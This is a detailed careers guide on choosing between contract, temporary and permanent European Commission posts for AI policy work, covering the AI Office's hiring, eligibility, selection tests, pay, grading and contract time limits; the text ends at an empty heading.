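# Choosing between contract, temporary and permanent EU posts for AI policy work

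## What are the three kinds of post, and which does the AI Office offer?

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, employs three kinds of staff who may work on artificial intelligence policy: permanent officials, temporary agents and contract agents. They can work in the same office on the same briefing, but the Commission selects them differently, does not pay them all on the same scale, and offers only officials a permanent career from the start.

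Many of the posts that interest people in AI policy are in the AI Office, the part of the Commission that implements and enforces the 2024 EU AI Act. The AI Office is Directorate A of the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT, also written DG CONNECT), not a separate body. It grew out of an existing AI unit, which the Commission restructured in May 2024 under Lucilla Sioli, as Kroet (2024) reported. Its units work on areas including regulation and compliance, AI safety and research funding. Staff request documents from the companies that build the most advanced models, evaluate those models, investigate possible infringements, and can order corrections or impose fines. They started enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

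### Officials, temporary agents and contract agents

Two laws define the categories: the Staff Regulations, which govern officials, and the Conditions of Employment of Other Servants (CEOS), which govern temporary and contract agents (the legal text calls them temporary and contract staff). Both are in the European Union's *Regulation No 31 (EEC), 11 (EAEC)* (1962). What follows is based on the consolidated version of 1 January 2026.

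The three kinds of post are easiest to tell apart in the budget. Each institution's section of the EU budget includes an establishment plan, a list of posts that fixes how many the institution has at each grade. Officials and temporary agents both hold posts on this list, officials by appointment and temporary agents by contract. Contract agents hold no listed post, and the institution pays them from a sum set aside for them as a group.

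Officials who do policy, legal or scientific work belong to the administrators' function group, AD, which has twelve grades from AD5 to AD16. Under the CEOS, temporary agents have the same grades and salary table. Contract agents have a separate, lower scale with four function groups. The highest, Function Group IV (FG IV), covers grades 13 to 18 and is for administrative, advisory and technical tasks supervised by officials or temporary agents. The minimum degree differs little between the categories. AD5, AD6 and FG IV require three years of university, while AD7 and above require a four-year degree, or a three-year degree and a year of experience.

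| Post | Place in the budget | Grades for policy work | Possible in the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Permanent post on the institution's list | AD5 to AD16 | Yes |
| Temporary agent 2(a) | Temporary post on the institution's list | AD5 to AD16 | Yes |
| Temporary agent 2(b) | Permanent post, on loan for a time | AD5 to AD16 | Yes |
| Temporary agent 2(d) | Permanent post on research and investment money, on loan for a time | AD5 to AD16 | Yes, if the post has that funding |
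| Temporary agent 2(f) | Temporary post on an EU agency's list | AD5 to AD16 | No |
| Contract agent 3a | No listed post | FG IV, 13 to 18 | Not for policy work |
| Contract agent 3b | No listed post | FG IV, 13 to 18 | Yes |

### Temporary agents, and the mistake about Article 2(f)

The letters in the table refer to Article 2 of the CEOS, and the letter on a temporary agent's contract settles where that person can work. (Two more letters matter little here: 2(c) covers people who assist political office-holders and political groups, and 2(e) covers national diplomats on secondment to the EU's diplomatic service.)

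The European Commission's *Make a Difference* (2026), a vacancy notice from its human resources department, DG HR, advertises a 2(b) post for a project officer at AD5 to AD7 on a team reviewing how the Commission works. The department had first published the post internally and to the other institutions, and had alerted people who had passed a competition for officials. Those groups keep priority, and the Commission can engage a temporary agent only if none of them fits the post best. Insiders have therefore already had a chance to take a 2(b) post by the time it opens to outsiders. For a 2(a) post, the Commission can skip the internal round and publish directly.

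The AI Office cannot hire temporary agents under Article 2(f), contrary to some advice to candidates. Article 2(f) covers temporary posts on an agency's budget list. For this purpose, an agency is an EU body whose founding act applies the Staff Regulations to it. The AI Office is a directorate inside a Commission department and has no such budget list. The confusion may come from the word "Office", or from the CEOS setting the same rules on contract length for 2(a) and 2(f). Candidates who want a 2(f) contract in a neighbouring field could look at an agency such as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Agencies run their own selections for these posts and normally recruit outsiders at AD5 to AD8. Over five years, they may make no more than a fifth of their AD engagements at AD9 to AD12.

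### Contract agents: 3a and 3b

Article 3a lets contract agents work in agencies, in the Commission's representations and delegations, and in certain other entities that an institution has set up by a specific legal act. At the Commission's headquarters, it covers only manual and administrative support. Article 3b covers contract agents "for auxiliary tasks", who do other kinds of work in an institution or stand in for absent staff. A 3a contract can become indefinite, while a 3b contract falls under a six-year limit.

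In its vacancy notices, the Commission tells candidates that contract agents can sometimes get indefinite contracts in "offices, agencies, delegations or representations". Despite the AI Office's name, the Commission evidently does not regard it as one of these entities, where 3a contracts are available. The Commission labels its AI Office contracts 3b, and the CEOS rules out 3b where 3a applies (apart from a narrow exception for delegation staff temporarily assigned to headquarters).

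### What the AI Office has advertised

The first calls, in March 2024, were for technology specialists and administrative assistants. The technology specialists were to be contract agents with a master's degree in a technical field and at least one year of experience, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site that the Future of Life Institute maintains. In December 2024 the European Commission announced two calls for lawyers and social scientists in *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). The call for legal officers, the Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2024), offered 3b contracts in FG IV.

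Later notices each advertised a single vacancy. The European Commission's *Make a Difference* (2025) advertised for a policy officer in the AI for Societal Good unit, preferably with a background in advanced AI technologies. The Commission's *Make a Difference* (2026) advertised for a legal officer in the regulation and compliance unit, with an August deadline. Both were 3b contract posts in FG IV.

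The largest recent call is the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), which appeared in July and closed on 8 September. The Commission expects about 40 contract agent jobs over 2027, all 3b, mainly in the regulation and compliance unit (A.2) and the AI safety unit (A.3). It asked each candidate to choose one of four profiles:

- Technology specialist (FG IV), with ten sub-profiles that run from interpretability and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) to chip supply chains.
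- Legal officer (FG IV).
- Operations specialist (FG IV), for the people who keep track of cases, correspondence and deadlines.
- Paralegal (FG III, the next function group down).

That list does not include policy officers, although the AI Office had recruited under that title in 2024 and 2025. A policy researcher without an engineering background would have had to apply under one of the less technical headings in the technology profile. The most promising are probably those for foresight experts, "sociotechnical" specialists (who study AI's effects on society) and risk-area specialists (who understand both AI and a particular danger, such as cyberattack or loss of control).

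### Who could apply

For all four profiles the European Commission required:

- citizenship of an EU member state, with full rights as a citizen;
- completion of any military service that the law imposes;
- character references;
- thorough knowledge of one official EU language and satisfactory knowledge of a second;
- a pass in CAST, the contract agents' test run by the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), though registration in the CAST database was enough at the time of application.

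Article 82 of the CEOS lets the hiring authority make exceptions to the citizenship rule. The Commission mentions no exception in the call, so a British or American researcher without an EU passport should assume they are ineligible.

Legal officers needed a master's degree in law and two years of relevant experience, or a bachelor's degree and three years. Paralegals needed a post-secondary diploma and two years. The Commission set no minimum years of experience for technology and operations specialists and instead described the skills it wanted, so the legal minimum for FG IV applies, which is normally a three-year degree.

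These requirements are looser in some respects than those of 2024. Technology specialists no longer need a master's degree. Lawyers needed a master's and three years of experience in EU digital legislation in 2024. Experience in competition or product safety law now counts too, although the Commission also requires hands-on compliance or investigation work. One explanation could be that the office has found it hard to recruit, the subject of Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

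The 40 jobs are also not certain. They depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, neither of which the EU had agreed when the Commission issued the call. The Commission also reserved the right to postpone, change or stop the recruitment. The long-term budget could affect even first contracts. These last one year, so anyone who starts after the beginning of January 2027 will still be on one in 2028, when that budget takes effect.

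### How many people work there

In May 2024 the Commission planned for the AI Office to have 140 people, some 80 of whom it still had to recruit. By December the German MEP Axel Voss counted only about 85, of whom about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, wanted more than 200. In 2025 the Commission's website gave the number as more than 125. In 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told an MEP that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported her reply, which is the best official count.

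The total of about 165 that circulated in the summer of 2026 is the size of the office after the 40 new hires, according to Nair (2026) in *The Enforcement Desk*. It looks like the 2025 figure plus 40. Adding 40 to Virkkunen's number would give more than 180. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. By late September, the New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

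Announcements of new hiring are even harder to add up. In November 2025, MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan for 53 more people. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported an expansion of 38 people the following July. It is unclear how far these figures overlap with each other or with the 40 jobs for 2027, and adding them together would probably count some jobs twice.

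Outside groups want much more. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose AI models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Eight think tanks repeated the figure in an open letter, which AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) covered in September. In November, Pour Demain and others asked EU leaders for full enforcement and for the capacity to verify AI companies' claims about their models, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A candidate can take these demands as a sign of political pressure, but the posts still depend on the budget.

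### How many of them are contract agents?

The Commission does not appear to have published a breakdown of AI Office staff by type of contract. Under the CEOS, it must report the numbers and types of its temporary and contract posts every year, but it does not have to break them down by department. Press reports don't help, since journalists tend to call all Commission staff "officials". The AI Office does have temporary agent posts, though they seem to appear only rarely on the public vacancy pages. In late 2024 the Commission advertised one that was open to outsiders, Lead Scientific Adviser for AI, at the senior grade of AD13. The CEOS would also allow 2(a) and 2(b) posts there at lower grades.

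Every unit in the office needs some officials or temporary agents, because FG IV contract staff work under their supervision. Outsiders do not see how most of them get their posts, because under the Staff Regulations the Commission must first notify its own staff of a vacant official post, and it looks further afield only if no transfer or promotion fills it. Public vacancy pages therefore show mainly contract jobs, whatever the real mix inside the office.

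## How does a candidate get each post, and how long does it take?

Candidates for a contract post at the AI Office sit a test only if a recruiter has already picked them out. Candidates for a permanent post take the tests first, along with all the other applicants. In 2026, 174,727 people applied. Candidates for a temporary post apply for a specific vacancy and usually take no test before the interview.

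Contract posts are generally quicker to get than permanent ones, though the wait can still exceed a year. People who advise candidates often say temporary posts are quicker too, but there is little evidence on this, and the one AI Office vacancy with known dates was slow to fill.

### Contract agents

EU departments recruit contract agents through CAST, a database of candidates. A candidate opens an EPSO account and registers, at any time of year, under the profile that best fits their education and experience. When a department needs a contract agent, its recruiters search the database and shortlist people whose profiles match, according to the European Commission's *Apply for temporary jobs*. They then invite the people they are interested in to take the tests, which candidates cannot take before being invited.

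The AI Office also runs calls of its own, which help its recruiters find people in a very large database. In the July 2026 call, the European Commission set out these steps:

1. Register in CAST for Function Group IV (or III, for paralegals).
2. Fill in a separate online form for DG CNECT by 8 September. The department considers only people who have done both.
3. Wait. DG CNECT keeps the forms and searches them each time a job comes up.
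4. If DG CNECT counts you among the best matches, take the CAST tests, attend an interview, or both.
5. If you pass, you may receive an offer. Neither the tests nor the interview commits the Commission to making one.

The tests are multiple-choice and cover verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning. According to *CAST Your Way into the EU* (2026), a set of slides for candidates, EPSO uses the same format in its competitions for officials, so practice for one should help with the other. EPSO's general call for CAST candidates sets the pass marks and how long a pass stays valid, so anyone who passed some years ago should check there whether the result still counts.

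Tests are held fairly often. *EPSO Competitions 2026*, a guide from EU Training, which sells preparation courses, listed sessions on 17 June and 22 July. EPSO's *Upcoming testing dates for Contract staff* (2025, updated August 2026) later added 6 October and 19 November. A candidate the AI Office picked out soon after the September deadline could therefore have taken the tests within a month or two. Most of the wait comes while the department looks for a match and a budget.

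Many people who register with CAST will presumably never hear anything, since there is no queue and departments contact only the people they want. This is frustrating for generalists but suits people with unusual skills. A recruiter who needs someone to test models for cyberattack risks can search for that skill, and the candidate must then pass the reasoning tests. In the officials' competition, by contrast, knowledge of AI gives a candidate almost no advantage.

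The European Commission may also, as an exception, hire someone as a contract agent if they have passed a competition for officials. This rule is in Article 2 of Decision C(2017) 6760 (2017), which governs the Commission's contract staff. It could help a person who is on a reserve list but has no offer of a permanent post.

### Temporary agents

In a notice for a temporary post in its human resources department, the European Commission (2025) described the usual steps. Candidates email a CV and an application form as a single file. A panel reads them and chooses a limited number of people to interview, in English or French and possibly another language. The Commission contacts only those people. The successful candidate then supplies diplomas and other evidence, has a medical check, and serves nine months' probation. The Commission sets the grade based on the person's qualifications and years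 of experience.

DG CNECT recruits policy staff this way too. The European Commission's *Policy Officer* (2026) advertises a temporary agent post at AD5 to AD7 in the unit that coordinates the Digital Decade, the EU's programme of digital targets for 2030. The unit is outside the AI Office, but the job is close to what many AI policy candidates want. Applications closed in June.

It was a 2(b) post, so officials and people on reserve lists had priority over outsiders. The Commission uses temporary agents partly because it has had too few people on its reserve lists, as it acknowledged in its *Commission Decision of 6.11.2025 on the general provisions for implementing Article 27* (2025). The AD5 competition should add almost 1,500 names to those lists, after which fewer 2(b) posts at the lower grades will probably go to outsiders.

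The best-documented recruitment at the AI Office has been slow. Applications for the post of Lead Scientific Adviser closed in December 2024, and it was still empty when Transformer reported on the office's hiring at least nine months later. The Commission may well fill a junior vacancy faster, since this post was very senior.

### Officials: the 2026 AD5 competition

EPSO opened the competition for AD5, the entry grade, on 5 February 2026 and closed applications on 10 March. Candidates needed a three-year degree, which they could finish as late as September, and two EU languages. They did not need any work experience. EPSO's *Notice of Open Competition* (2026) set the following tests:

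| Test | Length | Pass mark | Weight in the final ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal reasoning | 20 questions, 35 minutes | 10/20 | 35% |
| Numerical reasoning | 10 questions, 20 minutes | 10/20 together with abstract | None |
| Abstract reasoning | 10 questions, 10 minutes | 10/20 together with numerical | None |
| EU knowledge | 30 questions, 40 minutes | 15/30 | 25% |
| Digital skills | 40 questions, 30 minutes | 20/40 | 25% |
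| Essay on EU matters | 40 minutes | 5/10 | 15% |

The pass marks are low, but EPSO ranks everyone who passes the multiple-choice tests by their scores in verbal reasoning, EU knowledge and digital skills. It then marks the essays of only the top candidates, in principle no more than one and a half times the number of places, or 2,235 people. The best 1,490 of those go on the reserve list, if they are eligible. Candidates must pass numerical and abstract reasoning, but those scores don't count towards the ranking, so once candidates can pass safely, their time is better spent on the other subjects. EPSO publishes the background documents for the essay in advance and marks how well candidates write, not what they know.

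EPSO originally planned to give candidates their results only at the end. In June it split the tests into two stages, according to *EPSO news* (Revy, 2026), written for the same training firm. Candidates now get their reasoning test results first, and those who pass go on to the other tests, which EPSO expects to hold in the first half of 2027.

The reasoning tests began on 9 November, according to Euronews' *EPSO* (2026), and EPSO had scheduled them to run until 13 November. The results do not appear to be out yet. EPSO had set no dates for the second stage by 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Spain Challenges Commission Hiring Measures; Italy Makes Up 45.4% of EPSO Applicants* (2026). EPSO does not seem to have announced a date for the reserve list either. The second half of 2027 is a reasonable guess for the list, since EPSO still has to mark essays and check diplomas after the second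 stage.

### The odds

EPSO's *AD5 Graduates* (2026) gives a final count of 174,727 applicants for 1,490 places, or 117 per place. About nine in ten applicants did not already work for an EU institution.

Almost nobody had expected so many applicants, and the actual success rate of 0.85% is well below what was forecast. In February 2026 the usual forecast was 50,000 to 60,000 applicants and a success rate of about 3%, according to *EPSO exam*, a Euronews report by Batista Cabanas and Heinz. Some advisers estimated a chance of about 5% from the turnout in the previous competition, in 2019, but warned that many more people might apply.

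The 2019 competition was even harder, with 22,644 candidates for 147 places, or one place for every 154 candidates. Since then, the number of applicants has grown almost eightfold and the number of places tenfold.

The odds should be somewhat better for people who turn up. When EPSO tried out its new testing platform in January, 30% of the people it had invited did not take part, according to Batista Cabanas and Heinz. If the same share stayed away in November, there would be one place for about every 82 people who sat the tests. But another 9% in the trial failed because of probable technical faults or because EPSO disqualified them for breaking the test rules.

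### A place on the list is not a job

The 1,490 successful candidates will have no right to a post. EPSO gives the list to all the EU institutions, bodies and agencies, whose departments decide whom to interview. A candidate who wants to work on AI still has to persuade the AI Office, or another department with AI work, to choose them for a vacancy. The list lasts one year, according to Batista Cabanas and Heinz, and although EPSO can extend its lists, a candidate can't count on it. One estimate made before the competition, which was a guess, was that only about a third of the people on such a long list would get a job.

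### Specialist competitions

EPSO also runs specialist competitions, usually at AD6 or AD7, for people with relevant experience. These continued during the seven years without a general AD5 competition, and their reserve lists last three years. EPSO's director, Olivier Salles, told Batista Cabanas and Heinz that the specialist competitions have covered auditors, IT experts and lawyer-linguists.

None of the specialist competitions that EU Training listed as active in 2026 is for AI policy or digital regulation. The closest are those for IT experts and data management, which might suit an engineer who wants a permanent post. The competition for lawyer-linguists is of little use to a lawyer who wants to enforce the AI Act, since lawyer-linguists mainly make sure EU legal texts mean the same thing in every language. EPSO has moved several other competitions to 2027.

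### Is a contract post really quicker?

The AI Office's July call closed on 8 September 2026, for jobs that start at various points in 2027. New hires could therefore start between just under four months and almost sixteen months after the deadline. The planned timeline looked shorter in an earlier round, when the European Commission expected people to start from spring 2025 in AI Office jobs advertised in December 2024.

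The first test in the AD5 competition came nine months after applications opened. If the list appears in the second half of 2027, candidates will have waited between 17 and 23 months for it, and only then can they start looking for a post. Delays are common in EPSO competitions. In 2023 EPSO had to cancel a large competition for assistants and run it again.

So the common advice holds for contract posts, which are probably faster by a year or so. The gap could be smaller for an unlucky candidate. Someone the AI Office hires in December 2027 may start no earlier than an AD5 candidate whom a department recruits as soon as the list is out. CAST registration is always open, but anyone who missed the March deadline for the AD5 competition has to wait for the next one, and the last gap between competitions was seven years.

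Contract hiring is slow by private-sector standards, though. Transformer reported in 2025 that the AI Office's hiring took several months. Risto Uuk, who heads EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute in Brussels, told the publication that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. A candidate would be wise to keep other applications going and not resign from a job based only on an interview.

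### Does nationality matter?

Transformer identified pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities as one cause of delay. András Baneth, an EU careers consultant, doubted there was a hard rule and thought an unstated political wish for diversity was more likely. The Commission has since put a policy in writing.

Its decision of November 2025 gives each country a guiding rate, the minimum share of Commission staff that its nationals should make up:

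guiding rate = 0.8 × the country's share of seats in the European Parliament + 0.2 × its share of the EU's population

Germany, for example, has 96 of the 720 seats and between 18% and 19% of the population, which gives it a guiding rate of about 14.4%. The Commission treats a nationality as under-represented if its share of staff at AD5 to AD8 stays below 80% of its guiding rate for three years among officials alone, or for two years among officials and temporary agents together. For Germans, the 80% threshold is about 11.5%.

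Fifteen nationalities currently count as under-represented: Austrian, Cypriot, Czech, Danish, Dutch, Estonian, Finnish, German, Irish, Luxembourgish, Maltese, Polish, Portuguese, Slovak and Swedish. Their countries have nearly half of the EU's population but supplied only 23% of the AD5 applicants, while Italy supplied 45%.

For people from these countries, the European Commission can take four measures when it fills administrator posts:

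- interview at least one suitable candidate from an under-represented country for each post;
- prefer such a candidate when the merits are substantially the same;
- weigh the institution's need for balance alongside the wishes of the department that is hiring;
- set recruitment targets for departments.

It is not allowed to reserve posts for any nationality or lower its standards. The measures apply to temporary agents and to people on reserve lists, and do not affect the scoring of EPSO's tests. An Italian and a Dane with the same scores have the same chance of reaching the AD5 list, but the Dane may find it easier to get a job from it.

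These measures do not currently cover contract agents, but the Commission can extend them if it finds that imbalances among contract agents are worsening the imbalance among administrators. Under the formal rules, nationality should therefore matter least for contract posts, which the AI Office advertises most often. But Baneth's point about unstated political wishes still applies, and outsiders cannot easily check how much weight managers give to nationality.

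The policy may not last in its present form, because Spain has asked the EU's General Court to annul the articles that contain the measures. Spain accepts that geographical balance is a legitimate aim but argues that the measures discriminate by nationality and undermine selection on merit (Official Journal, *Case T-28/26*, 2026). The court had not ruled by 10 November, according to EconoTimes.

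## What does each post pay, and how does the pay rise?

An official or temporary agent at AD5 starts on €6,153 a month before allowances and tax. A contract agent in the lowest FG IV grade starts on €4,449, sometimes for much the same work. AD5 pays 38% more at the start, and the gap usually widens because officials can expect a promotion about every three years in the early grades, while a contract agent in the AI Office can normally expect at most one move to a higher grade.

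### Basic pay

The current salary tables took effect on 1 July 2025 and are in the Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 Annual Update of the Remuneration and Pensions* (2025). These are the monthly amounts at the first step of each grade, alone and with the expatriation allowance that most people who move to Brussels receive:

| Grade | Basic pay | With expatriation allowance |
|---|---|---|
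| FG IV, grade 13 | €4,449 | €5,164 |
| FG IV, grade 14 | €5,034 | €5,840 |
| FG IV, grade 16 | €6,445 | €7,476 |
| AD5 | €6,153 | €7,137 |
| AD6 | €6,961 | €8,075 |
| AD7 | €7,876 | €9,136 |

A contract agent in grade 16 earns more than an administrator at the first step of AD5, but normally needs 17 years of experience to start in grade 16.

The amounts in the table apply in Brussels and Luxembourg. Elsewhere the EU adjusts them for local prices, so a temporary agent at ENISA's headquarters in Greece gets 87% of the listed amount.

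The EU updates pay every year for all three kinds of staff, in line with prices in Belgium and Luxembourg and the pay of national civil servants. The last update was 3.0%, but higher pension contributions cut the average gain to 2.3% after deductions, according to Union Syndicale's *2025 Annual update* (2025). The 2026 update is due at the end of the year and will be backdated to 1 July. Union Syndicale, a staff union, expects it to exceed 3%, according to its *US Flash July 2026* (2026). An update of exactly 3% would raise grade 13 to about €4,583 and AD5 to about €6,337.

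### Who gets the expatriation allowance?

The expatriation allowance is 16% of the total of basic pay and any household and child allowances, with a minimum of €714.89 a month. Staff pay no tax on it. A single contract agent at the first step of grade 13 gets the minimum, because 16% of their pay would be €3 less.

Annex VII of the Staff Regulations limits the allowance more strictly than EU Jobs Aggregator's candidate guide, *How EU Salaries Work*, which describes it as being for staff who work outside their own country. For a job in Brussels, a candidate who has never been a Belgian national qualifies if they had neither their usual home nor their main job in Belgium during the five years ending six months before they start. Time spent working for another state or an international organisation does not count against them. Belgians and former Belgians qualify only if they have lived abroad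 for the previous ten years.

Foreigners who fail the residence test get a quarter of the allowance, or 4%. Many AI policy candidates already work in Brussels, so they may fail the test. At AD5, a Swede who has spent the past six years at a Brussels think tank would get about €246 a month, while one who moves from Stockholm would get €984.

Family allowances add €527 a month for each dependent child. Parents and many married staff also receive a monthly household allowance of €241 plus 2% of basic pay. Contract agents get the same child allowance as officials, so the difference in total pay between them is proportionally smaller for parents.

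### Tax and deductions

EU staff pay an EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, with rates that rise in bands from 8% to 45%. Before applying these rates, the EU subtracts social contributions and then a further 10% for expenses, so someone at AD5 with no children pays about 7% of basic pay in tax.

The pension contribution takes more than the tax does at these grades. The main deductions are:

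- **Pension:** 14.1% of basic pay since 1 July 2026, up from 13.1%, according to Union Syndicale.
- **Health and accident insurance:** 1.8% of basic pay.
- **Unemployment insurance:** 0.81% of basic pay above a fixed amount, for contract and temporary agents only.
- **Solidarity levy:** 6% of part of the salary. It takes about €60 a month at the first step of AD5 and nothing at the first step of grade 13.

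### Which grade does a recruit start at?

The Commission grades contract agents by experience. Its 2017 decision on contract staff, which does not appear to have been replaced, sets three entry grades for FG IV:

| Qualifications and experience | Entry grade |
|---|---|
| Less than 5 years | 13 |
| 5 to 17 years | 14 |
| 17 years or more | 16 |

Everyone starts at the first step of their grade. Experience counts from when the candidate first met the minimum requirements for the function group, normally on finishing a three-year degree. The European Commission also credits a later master's degree for its official length, if that is at least one academic year, and a doctorate for the time it actually took, up to three years. Paid traineeships count, and part-time work counts in proportion to the hours. The same period cannot count twice, so a doctoral student who also taught gets no extra credit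 for those years.

A candidate with a two-year master's degree and three years of work qualifies for grade 14, which pays €585 a month more than grade 13. The Commission sets the grade on the day a person enters service and does not normally revise it during the contract, so candidates benefit from collecting proof of every job and traineeship before they start. Degrees from outside the EU count only if a member state has recognised them as equivalent.

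The hiring department can ask for a higher grade, but it has to justify the request, for example by citing labour market conditions for the profile it is recruiting. That reason seems to fit engineers who can test advanced AI models, since AI companies pay them far more. It is unclear how often the AI Office has used this exception, but a candidate with a competing offer has good reason to ask about it before accepting the EU post.

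Officials have much less room to negotiate. Someone who passes the AD5 competition starts at AD5, whether they have just graduated or have worked for fifteen years. Under Article 32 of the Staff Regulations, the institution can credit experience with up to 24 months of seniority, enough to start a recruit on the second step, which adds €259 a month at AD5. Experienced people who want a higher starting grade need to pass a specialist competition at AD6 or AD7.

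For temporary agents, the contract sets the grade. A decision by the European Commission (2013) set two entry grades for administrators: AD5 for temporary needs, and AD8 for specialised functions that require at least nine years of experience. But the Commission has recently offered AD5 to AD7 for project and policy officers and AD13 for the AI Office's scientific adviser, so it has evidently changed the rule or made exceptions. This flexibility benefits people with several years of experience, because a temporary agent who starts at AD7 earns €1,724 a month more than a new AD5 official.

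### How does pay rise?

All three kinds of staff normally move up a step every two years, unless their work is unsatisfactory. The steps are worth more to administrators than to contract agents. The first step adds 4.2% to pay at AD5 but only 2.1%, or €93 a month, at contract agent grade 13.

Larger rises come from moving up a grade, and here the rules differ.

**Officials** become eligible for promotion after two years in a grade. Under Article 45 of the Staff Regulations, the institution compares their merits, considering their annual reports, use of languages and level of responsibility. Before their first promotion, officials must also show that they can work in a third EU language.

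Annex I of the European Union's Staff Regulations sets the percentage of officials in each grade that the budget should leave room to promote each year. The rate is 36% for AD5, AD6 and AD7, which implies an average wait of 2.8 years at each grade. The average is three years at AD8 and four years at each grade from AD9 to AD11. At this pace, an AD5 recruit reaches AD9, where basic pay starts at €10,083, after just over eleven years.

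No individual has a right to promotion on that schedule, but institutions can't ignore the rates. The administration of the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had been offering too few promotions until Union Syndicale won a court case against it. The union expects dozens more people there to be promoted this year as a result. It also warns that a possible reform of the Staff Regulations could affect careers, so today's averages may not hold for the next decade.

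**Temporary agents** in the Commission have no equivalent guarantee. The CEOS provides for reclassification of 2(f) agents, who work in agencies, after at least two years in a grade, but it has no such procedure for the 2(a), 2(b) and 2(d) agents whom the AI Office can hire. These agents can move to a post at a higher grade if the Commission agrees to amend their contract, but it is safer to assume that their pay will rise only by steps. Their starting grade therefore matters more than it does for officials.

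**Contract agents** are either 3a or 3b agents. The Commission holds a reclassification exercise every year for 3a agents, but not for the 3b agents who work in the AI Office. If a 3b agent started in the lowest grade of their function group, the Commission reviews their grade when it renews their contract after at least three years of service. It recounts their experience, including their years at the Commission, and moves them to grade 14 if they have at least five years.

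The timing of renewals can delay the review. If the AI Office gives someone a one-year contract and renews it for two years, the next renewal comes after exactly three years, and the review takes place then. If the first renewal is for three years instead, the review doesn't take place until the end of the fourth year.

Contract agents who start at grade 14 get no review. After six years, the longest a 3b contract can last, they will have gained only two steps, worth €212 a month, on top of the annual updates. This makes the starting salary important for an experienced person.

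### One candidate in two posts

The table compares the monthly pay of a hypothetical candidate as a 3b contract agent and as an AD5 official. She has a one-year master's degree and three years' work at a think tank in Berlin, which together count as four years of experience under the Commission's rules. She is single, has no children and moves to Brussels. The table uses the July 2025 salary tables and the current pension contribution throughout, so it excludes future annual pay updates. The net amounts are estimates.

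| | Grade and step | Basic pay | With expatriation allowance | Approximate net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract agent, year 1 | 13, step 1 | €4,449 | €5,164 | €4,200 |
| Official, year 1 | AD5, step 1 | €6,153 | €7,137 | €5,700 |
| Contract agent, year 6 | 14, step 2 | €5,139 | €5,961 | €4,800 |
| Official, year 6 | AD6, step 2 | €7,254 | €8,414 | €6,600 |

As a contract agent, she gains a step after two years and moves to grade 14 after three, if her renewal falls at the right time. As an official promoted at the average pace, she reaches AD6 shortly before the end of her third year and AD7 about halfway through her sixth, when her net pay would rise to about €7,100.

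Her net pay is about €1,500 a month higher as an official than as a contract agent in the first year, and about €1,800 higher at the start of the sixth. Over the six years, the difference adds up to roughly €120,000. An official who is never promoted would still be at the third step of AD5 in year six, earning about €6,100 net a month, or €1,300 more than the contract agent, so the difference does not depend mainly on promotion.

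The installation allowance, paid to staff who have to relocate, also depends on the post. A single official receives one month's basic pay. Under the CEOS, contract agents get a third of the full allowance if the Commission expects them to serve for less than two years. This candidate would get about €1,500 on a one-year contract, compared with about €6,150 as an official.

### How does this compare with pay elsewhere?

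In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year. In Brussels, grade 13 pays about €62,000 and grade 16 about €90,000, including the expatriation allowance. After the low EU tax, junior staff therefore lose little by choosing Brussels, but senior engineers could earn much more in London. Neither employer can match the pay at frontier AI companies. Anthropic's advertised salaries for research engineers in the United States often started above $300,000 in 2025, before any shares.

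## How long does each post last, and can it lead to a permanent one?

An official can normally stay until retirement at 66. A contract agent can work in the AI Office for six years at most, and under the Commission's 2013 policy the same limit normally applies to a temporary agent. Neither contract automatically becomes a permanent post. To become an official, an agent has to pass a competition, either an open one or one the Commission holds for its own staff.

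### Time limits

| Post | First contract | Renewals | Longest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary agent 2(a) | Up to 4 years | One, up to 2 years | 6 years, by Commission policy |
| Temporary agent 2(b) or 2(d) | Up to 4 years | One, up to 2 years | 6 years, by law |
| Temporary agent 2(f), agencies only | Fixed or indefinite | One for a fixed period, then indefinite | None |
| Contract agent 3a | 1 to 2 years, or 2 to 3 in delegations and representations | One of at least a year, then indefinite | None |
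| Contract agent 3b | 1 to 3 years | At least a year each | 6 years |

The limits for contract agents come from the CEOS and the European Commission's *Commission Decision on the general provisions for implementing Article 79(2)* (2017). The six years for 3b staff cover all function groups together, so a paralegal who spends three years in FG III and then becomes a legal officer in FG IV has three years left. The Commission cannot renew a contract after an interruption. The AI Office's first contracts last one year, so anyone who hopes to stay for six needs a renewal within months of finishing probation.

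The six-year limit on 3b contracts applies separately at each institution, so a contract agent who has reached it at the Commission could, in principle, start a new 3b contract at the European Parliament. Time on a 3b contract does not count towards an indefinite 3a contract. Contract agents in FG IV must also show that they can work in a third EU language before they get an indefinite 3a contract.

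Article 8 of the CEOS allows indefinite contracts for 2(a) and 2(f) temporary agents, but not for 2(b) and 2(d) agents, who fill permanent posts temporarily. However, the European Commission's *Commission Decision on policies for the engagement and use of temporary agents* (2013) limits the Commission's own 2(a) agents to four years plus two, although exceptions are possible.

A 2(b) contract can be much shorter than the maximum. If the Commission hires a temporary agent because its reserve lists have run out, it bases the length of the first contract on when it expects the next list, and generally offers no more than three years. Some new 2(b) contracts at AD5 may therefore be short, since the next list is on its way. The Commission decision that sets these rules also caps 2(b) agents at 3% of the Commission's permanent posts.

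### The seven-year cap

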